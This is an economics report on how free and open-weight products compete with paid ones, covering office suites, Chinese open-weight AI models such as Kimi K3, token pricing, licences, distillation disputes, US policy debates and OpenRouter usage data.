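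The offers Zurich collected suggested that openDesk subscriptions would be more expensive than comparable Microsoft licences. The code is free, but somebody has to host it, update it and answer questions from staff, and Microsoft spreads such costs over hundreds of millions of users. If openDesk costs more each year, Zurich would never recover the money it spent on switching.

Part of the gap between the German and Swiss figures arises because Schleswig-Holstein reports one year's budget for a project that is well under way, while Eraneos estimated the cost of a whole project in advance. Another difference is that Schleswig-Holstein was mainly replacing Office programs and an email system, whereas the Swiss administrations already used the wider Microsoft 365 bundle. Leaving seems to get more expensive as customers adopt more of the bundle.

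Schleswig-Holstein and Zurich were worried mainly about depending on a foreign supplier and about American laws that might give US authorities access to their data, rather than about price. These worries lower the price ceiling by reducing the extra value of Microsoft's product. A government could become worried enough to leave at any price, but most private companies have shown less concern.

### Where Google won users

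Google did best among people who had little invested in Excel and so, like people new to the web in the 1990s, had almost no switching costs. It gave schools its suite for free, and cheap laptops running ChromeOS made the suite easy to adopt. Many start-ups also chose it because they had no old macros and often cared more about editing together than about advanced formulas.

Microsoft cut its prices for the same groups. By 2007 it sold a $149 home and student edition of Office that a family could install on three PCs. From 2010 it offered free online versions of Word and Excel, which cut the price for light users to zero, and it later gave schools free subscriptions. Google was probably not the only reason, because Microsoft was also competing with piracy and OpenOffice.

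The price for businesses did not fall. Google's products compete more closely with Microsoft 365 than LibreOffice does, and LexisNexis' *Microsoft to lift productivity suite prices for businesses, governments* described growing competition from Google when Microsoft announced its 2026 price increase. But Google also charges companies. In January 2025 it raised the price of its Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month as it added AI features. Microsoft's plan of the same name has cost $14 since July 2026, and each company's cheapest business plan costs $7.

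Microsoft's closest rival for business customers is a paid product, and its price increase gave Microsoft more room to raise its own prices. A company can easily find a free spreadsheet but will have much more trouble finding a free suite with support, storage and security. List prices may not reflect all the competition, because either vendor can offer discounts to customers who threaten to leave, as Microsoft did in Munich.

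### A model of paid and free products

Switching costs explain why existing customers stay, but new customers arrive every year and could gradually shift the market to the free product. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) presents a mathematical model of competition between a paid product and a free one. The model was based on Windows and Linux, but much of the reasoning applies to office software.

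The model has two products, one sold by a profit-seeking company and one that is free. New buyers keep arriving and choosing between them. Each choice makes the chosen product a little more valuable to later buyers, which *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* calls "demand-side learning". For example, a popular product attracts compatible programs, and its makers learn from more users. The paid product starts with more users.

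A simplified version gives the most that a new buyer would pay:

highest price = value of the paid product at its current share − value of the free product at its current share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each product gains $2 of value for every percentage point of market share, and that the free product's better design adds another $40.

| Paid product's share | Its value | Free product's value | Highest price |
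|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $180 | $60 | $120 |
| 75% | $150 | $90 | $60 |
| 60% | $120 | $120 | $0 |
| 50% | $100 | $140 | Below zero |

With 90% of the market, the seller can charge up to $120 for a product that would lose to the free one if both had the same number of users. But buyers in the full model differ in what they will pay, so a high price sends some of them to the free product. Losing them lowers the price the seller can charge next year. A patient seller therefore charges less than it could, giving up revenue now to have a larger share later. The free product can't respond with a lower price because it already costs nothing.

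Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that if a paid product and a free one cost the same to supply and the paid one starts ahead, the free one never takes the lead, even if it would eventually have been better. The two can coexist indefinitely, with the free product keeping the buyers least willing to pay.

The result fails if large buyers choose the free product for reasons other than their own immediate benefit. A government that moves 60,000 computers to LibreOffice gives developers a reason to improve it and suppliers a reason to support its file formats, which makes it easier for the next government to switch. Microsoft therefore has a reason to offer such buyers special discounts. The result can also fail if the paid product costs more to supply than the free one, since its seller may then be unable to afford a price low enough to protect its share. It can also fail on a new platform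 where the paid product's existing users matter little. Linux never displaced Windows on desktop PCs, but it became the main operating system for cloud servers and, as the core of Android, for phones.

Microsoft's behaviour only partly fits the model. Free versions for schools and light users look like an investment in future customers. The 30–43% increase in consumer prices looks more like a company using a lead it considers safe to make more money. If the model is right, overcharging would do its damage slowly, as new users chose other products, so two years of subscriber figures would show little of it.

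Excel's protection against free rivals also depends on its users making it more valuable to one another. If Benedict Evans is right that foundation models lack this network effect, a popular model has no comparable defence against a free one, unless the agents and other products built on it give users other reasons to stay.

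## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 as tests of open-weight competition

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model in mathematics and science and cost about 4% as much per token. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best closed models but cost five to seven times as much per token as R1 had. Share prices fell after both releases. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy argues that R1 alarmed investors in computer chips, while K3 did the most damage to companies selling similar models.

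### The price of a token and the cost of a task

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, which the customer sends, and $2.19 per million output tokens, which the model writes. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model, compared with outside estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted it. But other companies could download R1 and measure the cost of running it themselves.

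Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for K3, which came third on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. These prices make K3 look like a bigger bargain than it was. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and some write far more than others. Ignoring input tokens, what matters to the customer is:

cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

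K3 generated about 130 million output tokens during the index's tests, while the median model generated about 63 million. At $15 per million, K3's output tokens cost $1,950, four-fifths of its $2,437 bill. If K3 had generated only the median amount, the bill would have been about $1,430.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
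| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests cost only 29% less. K3 was also less than half as fast. Taboga concludes that K3 was close to the frontier in both capability and price.

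The bill for the tests includes failed attempts, so it doesn't quite measure the cost of a finished task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts K3 and Fable 5 two points apart on the index, so the correction is probably small for them. The saving also depends on the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

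### Who lost money on the stock market

For R1, Taboga measured price changes from 24 to 27 January 2025, when investors seem to have grasped its importance. For K3, the period was 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
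| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

R1's reported training cost suggested that AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which would explain the fall in Nvidia's share price. That fear proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, as cheaper tokens encouraged people to use many more of them.

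K3 gave customers another supplier at existing prices and came with no such claim about costs. Shares fell most at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend heavily on their models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large cloud, shopping or gaming businesses, and their shares barely moved.

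This reading is plausible, but Taboga warns that the figures are not estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Zhipu and MiniMax have no January 2025 prices, so we can't tell from the table whether R1 would have hurt them just as much.

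K3 also cost 3.4 times as much as GLM-5.2 to run through the same tests, so it had little appeal for customers who had chosen GLM because it was cheap. Investors may instead have concluded that Zhipu had lost its chance to charge frontier prices for its next model.

### How open weights hold prices down

A permissive licence lets many companies host the same weights alongside the developer. Hosting then comes close to Bertrand's market of identical sellers, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

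Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares 22 hosts of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, for a customer who uses 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month. Moonshot would charge this customer $263. Eleven hosts charge less, and the cheapest charges $204. A closed developer whose model is only slightly better than K2.6 therefore has to compete with the cheapest of these hosts, whatever Moonshot charges.

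Moonshot changed the terms for K3. Its earlier licence required very large companies to display the model's name, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains. The K3 licence, published by Moonshot AI, adds that a company selling access to the model must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million of annual revenue. Almost every cloud company that sells access to models exceeds that threshold, and Moonshot will probably take a share of the revenue, according to the blog Interconnected. For most hosts, the lowest price they can sustain is then:

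lowest price for K3 = cost of running it + payment to Moonshot

The payment works like a royalty, and competition between hosts cannot remove it. The testing company Artificial Analysis compared seven hosts and found that the three cheapest, including Moonshot, each charged an average of $2.31 per million tokens. None of the seven undercut Moonshot, whereas half of K2.6's hosts did.

Some competition remains. Hosts charge different amounts for a whole task even when their token prices match. In another comparison by Artificial Analysis, the cost per task was $1.81 with the host Nebius and $2.37 with Moonshot. Doubleword, another host, sells K3 at half price to customers who can wait overnight. Companies may also run K3 for internal use without paying Moonshot, so a large customer can avoid the royalty if it has enough computers.

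Moonshot also faces competition from other models. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that K3's successor came out in October at $2 and $10, a third less than K3. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much per token. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

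### How far behind open models are

An open model limits the price of a closed one only on tasks that both can do. In its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had been about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning.

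Other evaluators find a longer lag. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. It found the model roughly level with American rivals on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but weaker on several tests DeepSeek left out. Public rankings may therefore make open models look like closer substitutes than they are.

K3's results were similarly uneven. British and American government testers asked it to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects.

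Mozilla, which supports open models, translates the lag into the length of tasks that models can handle. The measure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For closed models, this length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months gives closed models an advantage of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. A closed developer can charge a large premium for tasks between those lengths, but only for the few months until open models catch up. Other closed developers may catch up sooner. In *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, the Chinese commentator 心怡 (2026) counts 21 changes at the top of one popular leaderboard in 39 months.

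Even a small advantage can be worth paying for. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than $0.50 with DeepSeek. If the programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the American model covers its extra cost if it saves about six more minutes per hour than DeepSeek.

### Scarce computers and cautious customers

Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because demand had nearly exceeded its capacity (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). It kept serving existing customers and promised to admit new ones in batches. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) linked the pause to China's shortage of AI chips.

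Other companies could help meet the demand once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after the launch. But the files alone take up 1.56 terabytes, so running K3 requires a lot of expensive hardware. Free weights remove one barrier to entry, but a host still has to buy or rent computers, so Kreps and Scheinkman's argument about limited capacity applies to open models too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

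Many customers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, also need promises about where their data goes, how reliable the service will be and who pays for damage when a model fails. Downloaded weights come with no such promises. A company that hosts the model can make them, but that raises its costs and makes its service less like a commodity.

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Among the 1,411 developers who answered a question about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. A better open model would therefore not be enough to make many companies switch.

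Chinese models raise a further concern, because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. A customer that runs the weights on its own computers avoids sending data to China, but still has to check the model for hidden flaws and censorship.

### China's price war and the rises that followed

Chinese developers have already been through the price collapse that the commodity argument predicts. 心怡 recounts that DeepSeek cut its price in May 2024 to about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Within about two weeks, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had advertised a price 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba had cut prices by 97% and Baidu had made its main models free.

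Large cloud companies could accept the losses to attract customers for their other services, but start-ups could not. Some start-ups had running costs above the prices their larger rivals charged. In January 2025, 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models.

Prices then began to rise. DeepSeek raised its output price by 50% in 2025, and Zhipu charged 67–100% more when it released GLM-5 in February 2026. In July, DeepSeek began charging double for its flagship model at busy times. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised output prices again in August, to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

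These increases show that a price war need not keep prices at zero, as one would expect if some competitors leave and the rest run short of capacity. But they don't show that selling models had become very profitable. GLM-5 and K3 were better than the models they replaced and may have cost more to run. DeepSeek charges double at busy times, which suggests that computers are scarce, and other hosts can undercut its higher prices if they have spare capacity. 心怡 expects the surviving companies to earn thin profits, like producers in other commodity markets.

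### Who pays for open models

Open models can hold down future prices only if someone keeps training new ones. Nvidia has one of the strongest reasons to do so, because it sells chips and gains when cheap models lead people to use more computing. Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to open-weight models. That is about one month of its revenue in early 2026.

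Gee compares this with Intel's decision to make motherboards in the 1990s. Intel had about 85% of the processor market, so cutting processor prices to sell more PCs would have cost it a great deal. Instead, it sold cheap motherboards, which pushed down the price of the whole PC while discounting only about 15% of motherboards. Similarly, Nvidia can make AI cheaper without cutting the price of its chips.

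Meta's motive is less clear. In October 2026 it released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model. Patience writes that Meta makes no money directly from either and has no cloud business to sell them through. Meta can pay for open models out of its advertising profits, but it could stop publishing them if its plans changed.

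Moonshot has no comparable business to pay for its models. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. Open weights later brought it users and publicity that it could not easily have bought, according to Interconnected. They also let other companies serve customers when Moonshot lacked the computers to do so. But those companies took revenue that Moonshot might have earned, which probably explains the new licence. MiniMax's M2.7 licence is stricter and bans commercial use without written permission, according to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by the commentator Old Zhang's AI Learning.

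If more Chinese developers impose such terms, customers can still download good models, but hosts will have to pay for the right to sell them. Prices could then rise even though the models remain nominally open. Alibaba is under less pressure to charge because it can use its models to attract cloud customers. American companies also offer alternatives, including smaller models from OpenAI and Google. Tunguz (2026) lists a large American model from the start-up Thinking Machines, released in July under a licence that permits commercial use.

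### Training on a rival's outputs

Developers can also keep open models cheap through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger closed model and training their own model on the answers. If this works well, each closed developer's spending on training also lowers its competitors' training costs.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. 心怡 reports that Anthropic later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to train K3 and that Moonshot credited its own architecture instead. No court has ruled on the dispute. Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

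Taboga also gives a reason to doubt that distillation can fully close the gap. A model that copies another learns what to do in situations the stronger model reaches, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose that at each step it has a small, independent chance ε of departing from what the stronger model would do. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the copying model has a 1% chance of departing from the original model's behaviour at each step, it will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. It may then face a situation for which it has no examples. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the model practise on real tasks after distillation, so this calculation doesn't set a limit on what Chinese companies can achieve.

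The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results on software attacks. But K3 did well on long office projects, which counts against a simple version of this theory, in which distillation makes a model worse at long tasks in general.

Closed developers are also making distillation harder. They often hide or summarise a model's reasoning, the most useful material to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. Moonshot now wants similar protection, and Databricks forbids customers of its Kimi service from training competing models on the outputs.

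### Proposed restrictions in the United States

American officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding some Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The debate resumed after K3's release. OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about Chinese open models, 心怡 reports, while nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block them.

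Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others had published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google later signed it. The companies' positions largely match their commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when models are cheap, whereas Anthropic could charge more if its customers had fewer alternatives. Safety and national security are separate reasons for restrictions, and a company's commercial interest doesn't make them wrong.

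By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List. In November it was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule would leave the token price unchanged but hurt the reputations of companies that use Chinese models, so closed American developers could charge more.

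A full ban would be hard to enforce once people had downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. K3's licence may have created such a point. Interconnected points out that Moonshot made its model easier to restrict by asking hosts to pay. American courts might treat a free download as an exchange of information that the government cannot easily prohibit, but a contract between Moonshot and an American host is an ordinary business transaction.

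If restrictions cut American companies off from new Chinese models, those companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but an open model that is four months behind closed models today would be ten months behind after half a year. Closed developers could then charge more for their lead, unless Nvidia, Meta or another company outside China released a better open model.

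## What buyers on OpenRouter and Azure choose when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers use hundreds of models, both open-weight and closed, through one API. To move an app from Claude to DeepSeek, a developer only has to change the model's name in the request. OpenRouter charges the seller's price for each model and adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. It publishes a ranking of the most-used models.

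The commodity argument should hold up better on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else. With switching costs close to zero, a closed model can cost more than an open-weight one only if buyers think it is worth more. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Most build apps, many at young companies, and about half of their tokens go on programming. Large enterprises usually negotiate contracts with a model's developer or buy through a cloud company such as Microsoft instead, and a company happy with one closed model has little reason to pay OpenRouter's fee.

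OpenRouter also handLed just under 1% of the market for inference, according to an estimate by Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. OpenRouter's figures leave out open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". OpenRouter's data are therefore better evidence of how buyers behave when they can switch easily than of anyone's share of the whole market.

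### Cheaper models that most buyers passed over

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed study of these buyers, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and token counts for nearly every model on OpenRouter, partly from old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. They also had Microsoft's records of how much each customer of its Azure cloud service used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third also works at Amazon.

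They used the same kind of regression as Gandal's study of spreadsheets to estimate how the prices of 152 models varied with their score on the Intelligence Index, age, developer, whether their weights were open and a few other features. The coefficient for open weights was −2.00, and e^−2 is about 0.135, so an open-weight model cost about 87% less than a closed one with the same score. The figure ranged from 85% to 91% depending on which other features they included. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only the OpenRouter data, and again put the difference at about 90%. These are prices per token, so the saving on a finished task is smaller if the open-weight model generates more tokens.

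Most buyers still chose closed models in 2025. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly figures, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's cheap closed model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. They write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, but the weekly figures were higher than that for part of the year.

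Few buyers were paying for the best models either. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the index, while about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. These figures support Evans's view that many uses don't need a frontier model. The figures don't explain why so many buyers who could do without one still paid for a closed model.

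Nagle and Yue tried to put a value on that choice. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open-weight alternative with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more use. They then calculated what customers would have saved by moving all their usage to the better and cheaper model. The median result, across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement, was 70.6% of spending. Applied to the whole market, this gives:

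$35.1 billion × 70.6% ≈ $24.8 billion a year

Nagle and Yue extrapolated the $35.1 billion from a market estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The calculation assumes that buyers everywhere behave like the 1% on OpenRouter, and that only benchmarks and token prices matter to them. Nagle and Yue don't believe the second assumption. They list other reasons to stay with a closed model, including prompts tailored to it, legal recourse when things go wrong, and qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Some buyers may not have noticed the alternatives. The $24.8 billion therefore includes both money that customers wasted and money they spent on things they wanted, and the data can't separate the two. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

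Their headline price ratio needs some care. They write that closed models cost six times as much as open-weight ones, but the average prices they report, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, give a ratio of 8.1. The lower ratio comes from a separate average, in which open-weight models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, or 6.4 times less. Their market shares provide a check. Closed models had 79.3% of tokens and 95.8% of revenue, so the revenue per token differed by:

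(95.8 ÷ 79.3) ÷ (4.2 ÷ 20.7) ≈ 6

The ratio of six is probably closer to what customers paid, because the revenue figures include output tokens while the average prices cover only input tokens. The savings estimate doesn't depend on either ratio, since Nagle and Yue calculated it model by model.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

If models were commodities, a small price cut should bring in many customers. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. The findings of two OpenRouter studies seem to conflict, mainly because the studies compare different things.

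Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model to see how a host's share of the model's tokens changed with its price relative to other hosts' prices. The elasticity was −1.11, so a host that cut its price by 1% gained about 1.1% more tokens. Differences in model quality can't distort this result because the weights are the same.

Demand responds to price far less than Bertrand's theory predicts for identical sellers. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software favours low prices when it chooses a host for customers who express no preference.

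One reason is that hosts of the same weights don't provide the same service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested competing hosts of six open-weight models with identical questions. For the same model and task, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times by a factor of up to 68. Accuracy on mathematics problems ranged from 40% to 75% among eleven hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Hosts may compress the weights to save memory, run different software or cut off long answers. In larger tests, most hosts of a model scored about the same, but a few did much worse, especially on problems with several steps.

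A higher price reliably bought more speed but not more accuracy. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was too inaccurate to count as equivalent to the best. A customer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest good one could typically save half of what the most expensive one charged. But testing takes time, and the right choice changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days. Buyers who can't see quality have a reason to ignore a low price, so competition between hosts is weaker than one would expect from their number.

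The second study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), comes from staff of OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz. It compares different models, using data on more than 100 trillion tokens, and found that a model's use varied little with its price. On its own, this might suggest that buyers hardly care about price.

Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $1, and both sell the same amount because the first is much better. A graph of price against use would be flat, but the first model might still lose most of its customers if its price rose to $20. The flat graph shows that many buyers will pay more for some models than for others, but not how many of them would stay after a price rise.

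*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) partly corrects for this by controlling for measured capability, speed and developer when it compares models. The table shows its estimate beside the others.

| What the study compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Hosts of the same open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.11 |
| Different open-weight models and hosts, without allowing for model quality (Demirer and colleagues) | −0.55 |
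| Different models, allowing for capability (Zhang and colleagues) | About −0.7 |
| Different models, without allowing for quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Close to zero |

The estimates across models are almost certainly too small to describe what happens when a seller changes its price. A seller that maximises its immediate profit sets its price so that:

Lerner index = 1 ÷ elasticity (ignoring the minus sign)

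An elasticity of 0.7 would give an index of 143%, but the index can't exceed 100%. Either buyers respond more strongly to price than this, or sellers are keeping prices low to win customers for later. Zhang and colleagues point out that expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks don't measure, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Sellers rarely change a closed model's price after release, so there are few chances to measure buyers' response directly.

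### The reversal in 2026

By late 2025, open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues thought the market had settled into an equilibrium at roughly 30%. It lasted only a few months. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* follows the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
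|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026. The four labs' volume grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months. It nearly tripled in the last six, but use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold in that time.

Chinese models account for much of this growth. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, cites a CNBC investigation which found that Chinese models supplied 4.5% of the tokens American companies bought on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week after early February 2026. By late July the share was about 60%, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Kimi K3 can't have caused most of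 the change, because it came out only four days before the July week in Taboga's table.

Later figures suggest the shift has lasted. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), which contains machine-written summaries of a November announcement, puts open-weight models at 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 26.8% a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that customers used 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models in the top nine supplied 111 trillion (53%), although their combined volume fell 6.7% from the week before.

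This also happened on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models had 56% of tokens there in August. But Vercel's customers are also developers who can switch easily, so this doesn't show that banks or hospitals moved too.

The reversal suggests that the 2025 figures did not reflect lasting loyalty to closed models. Whatever kept buyers from choosing cheaper models that year did not stop them once those models improved. Part of the change may also come from agents, including coding agents, which became OpenRouter's largest applications by 2026. Agents can use enormous numbers of tokens on a single job, which makes a low price per token more attractive.

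### Why token share is not revenue share

A model that costs six times as much per token needs only a sixth of the tokens to bring in the same revenue. Using Nagle and Yue's average prices, a 23% share of tokens for closed models would give them this share of spending:

(23% × $1.86) ÷ (23% × $1.86 + 77% × $0.23) ≈ 71%

This is only an illustration, because it combines 2025 prices with July 2026 shares and treats every model except the four labs' closed ones as a cheap open-weight model. If closed models cost six times as much instead of eight, their share of spending falls to 64%.

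Actual spending shows the same pattern. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 13 April 2026 but only 15.3% of the spending. Closed models took 84.7%, so they earned about 5.2 times as much per token. If that ratio had still held in July, a 23% share of tokens would have given closed models 61% of spending.

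The clearest example is Anthropic, which had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of all spending, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Its customers were paying about seven times as much per token as everyone else, even though switching to a cheaper model took only a small edit. They may be wrong about what they get for the money, but they can't all be paying more just to avoid switching.

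Total spending was also growing quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold and the average price fell by 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, so spending rose 7.6-fold. Even if the closed models' share of spending had fallen from 95% to 60% over that period, their revenue would have risen almost fivefold.

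Cheaper tokens can't explain all of the growth, because agents also became more capable and more popular during 2026. These figures would give an elasticity of about 2, but that value attributes all of the growth to lower prices. The growth in spending may also be ending. In the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose by 39% while spending hardly changed.

### One model at a time

Few customers seem to spread their work across several models, despite the routing software that Narayanan and Kapur describe. In the Azure data, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of these companies sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues think the companies were mainly experimenting with the other models.

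The Azure records cover larger and more established companies than OpenRouter's, but nearly all the widely used models on Azure during this period came from OpenAI. A company that used GPT on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear in the Azure records to use only one model.

OpenRouter has no such gap, and its customers also concentrate their use on few models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 35.8% of applications used more than one model in the latest month it covers.

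Developers who use one model at a time can still switch readily. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the site at some point during the year. A developer can test a new model in an afternoon and then move everything to it. Sellers therefore compete for all of a customer's business at each new release, and a small advantage can win it.

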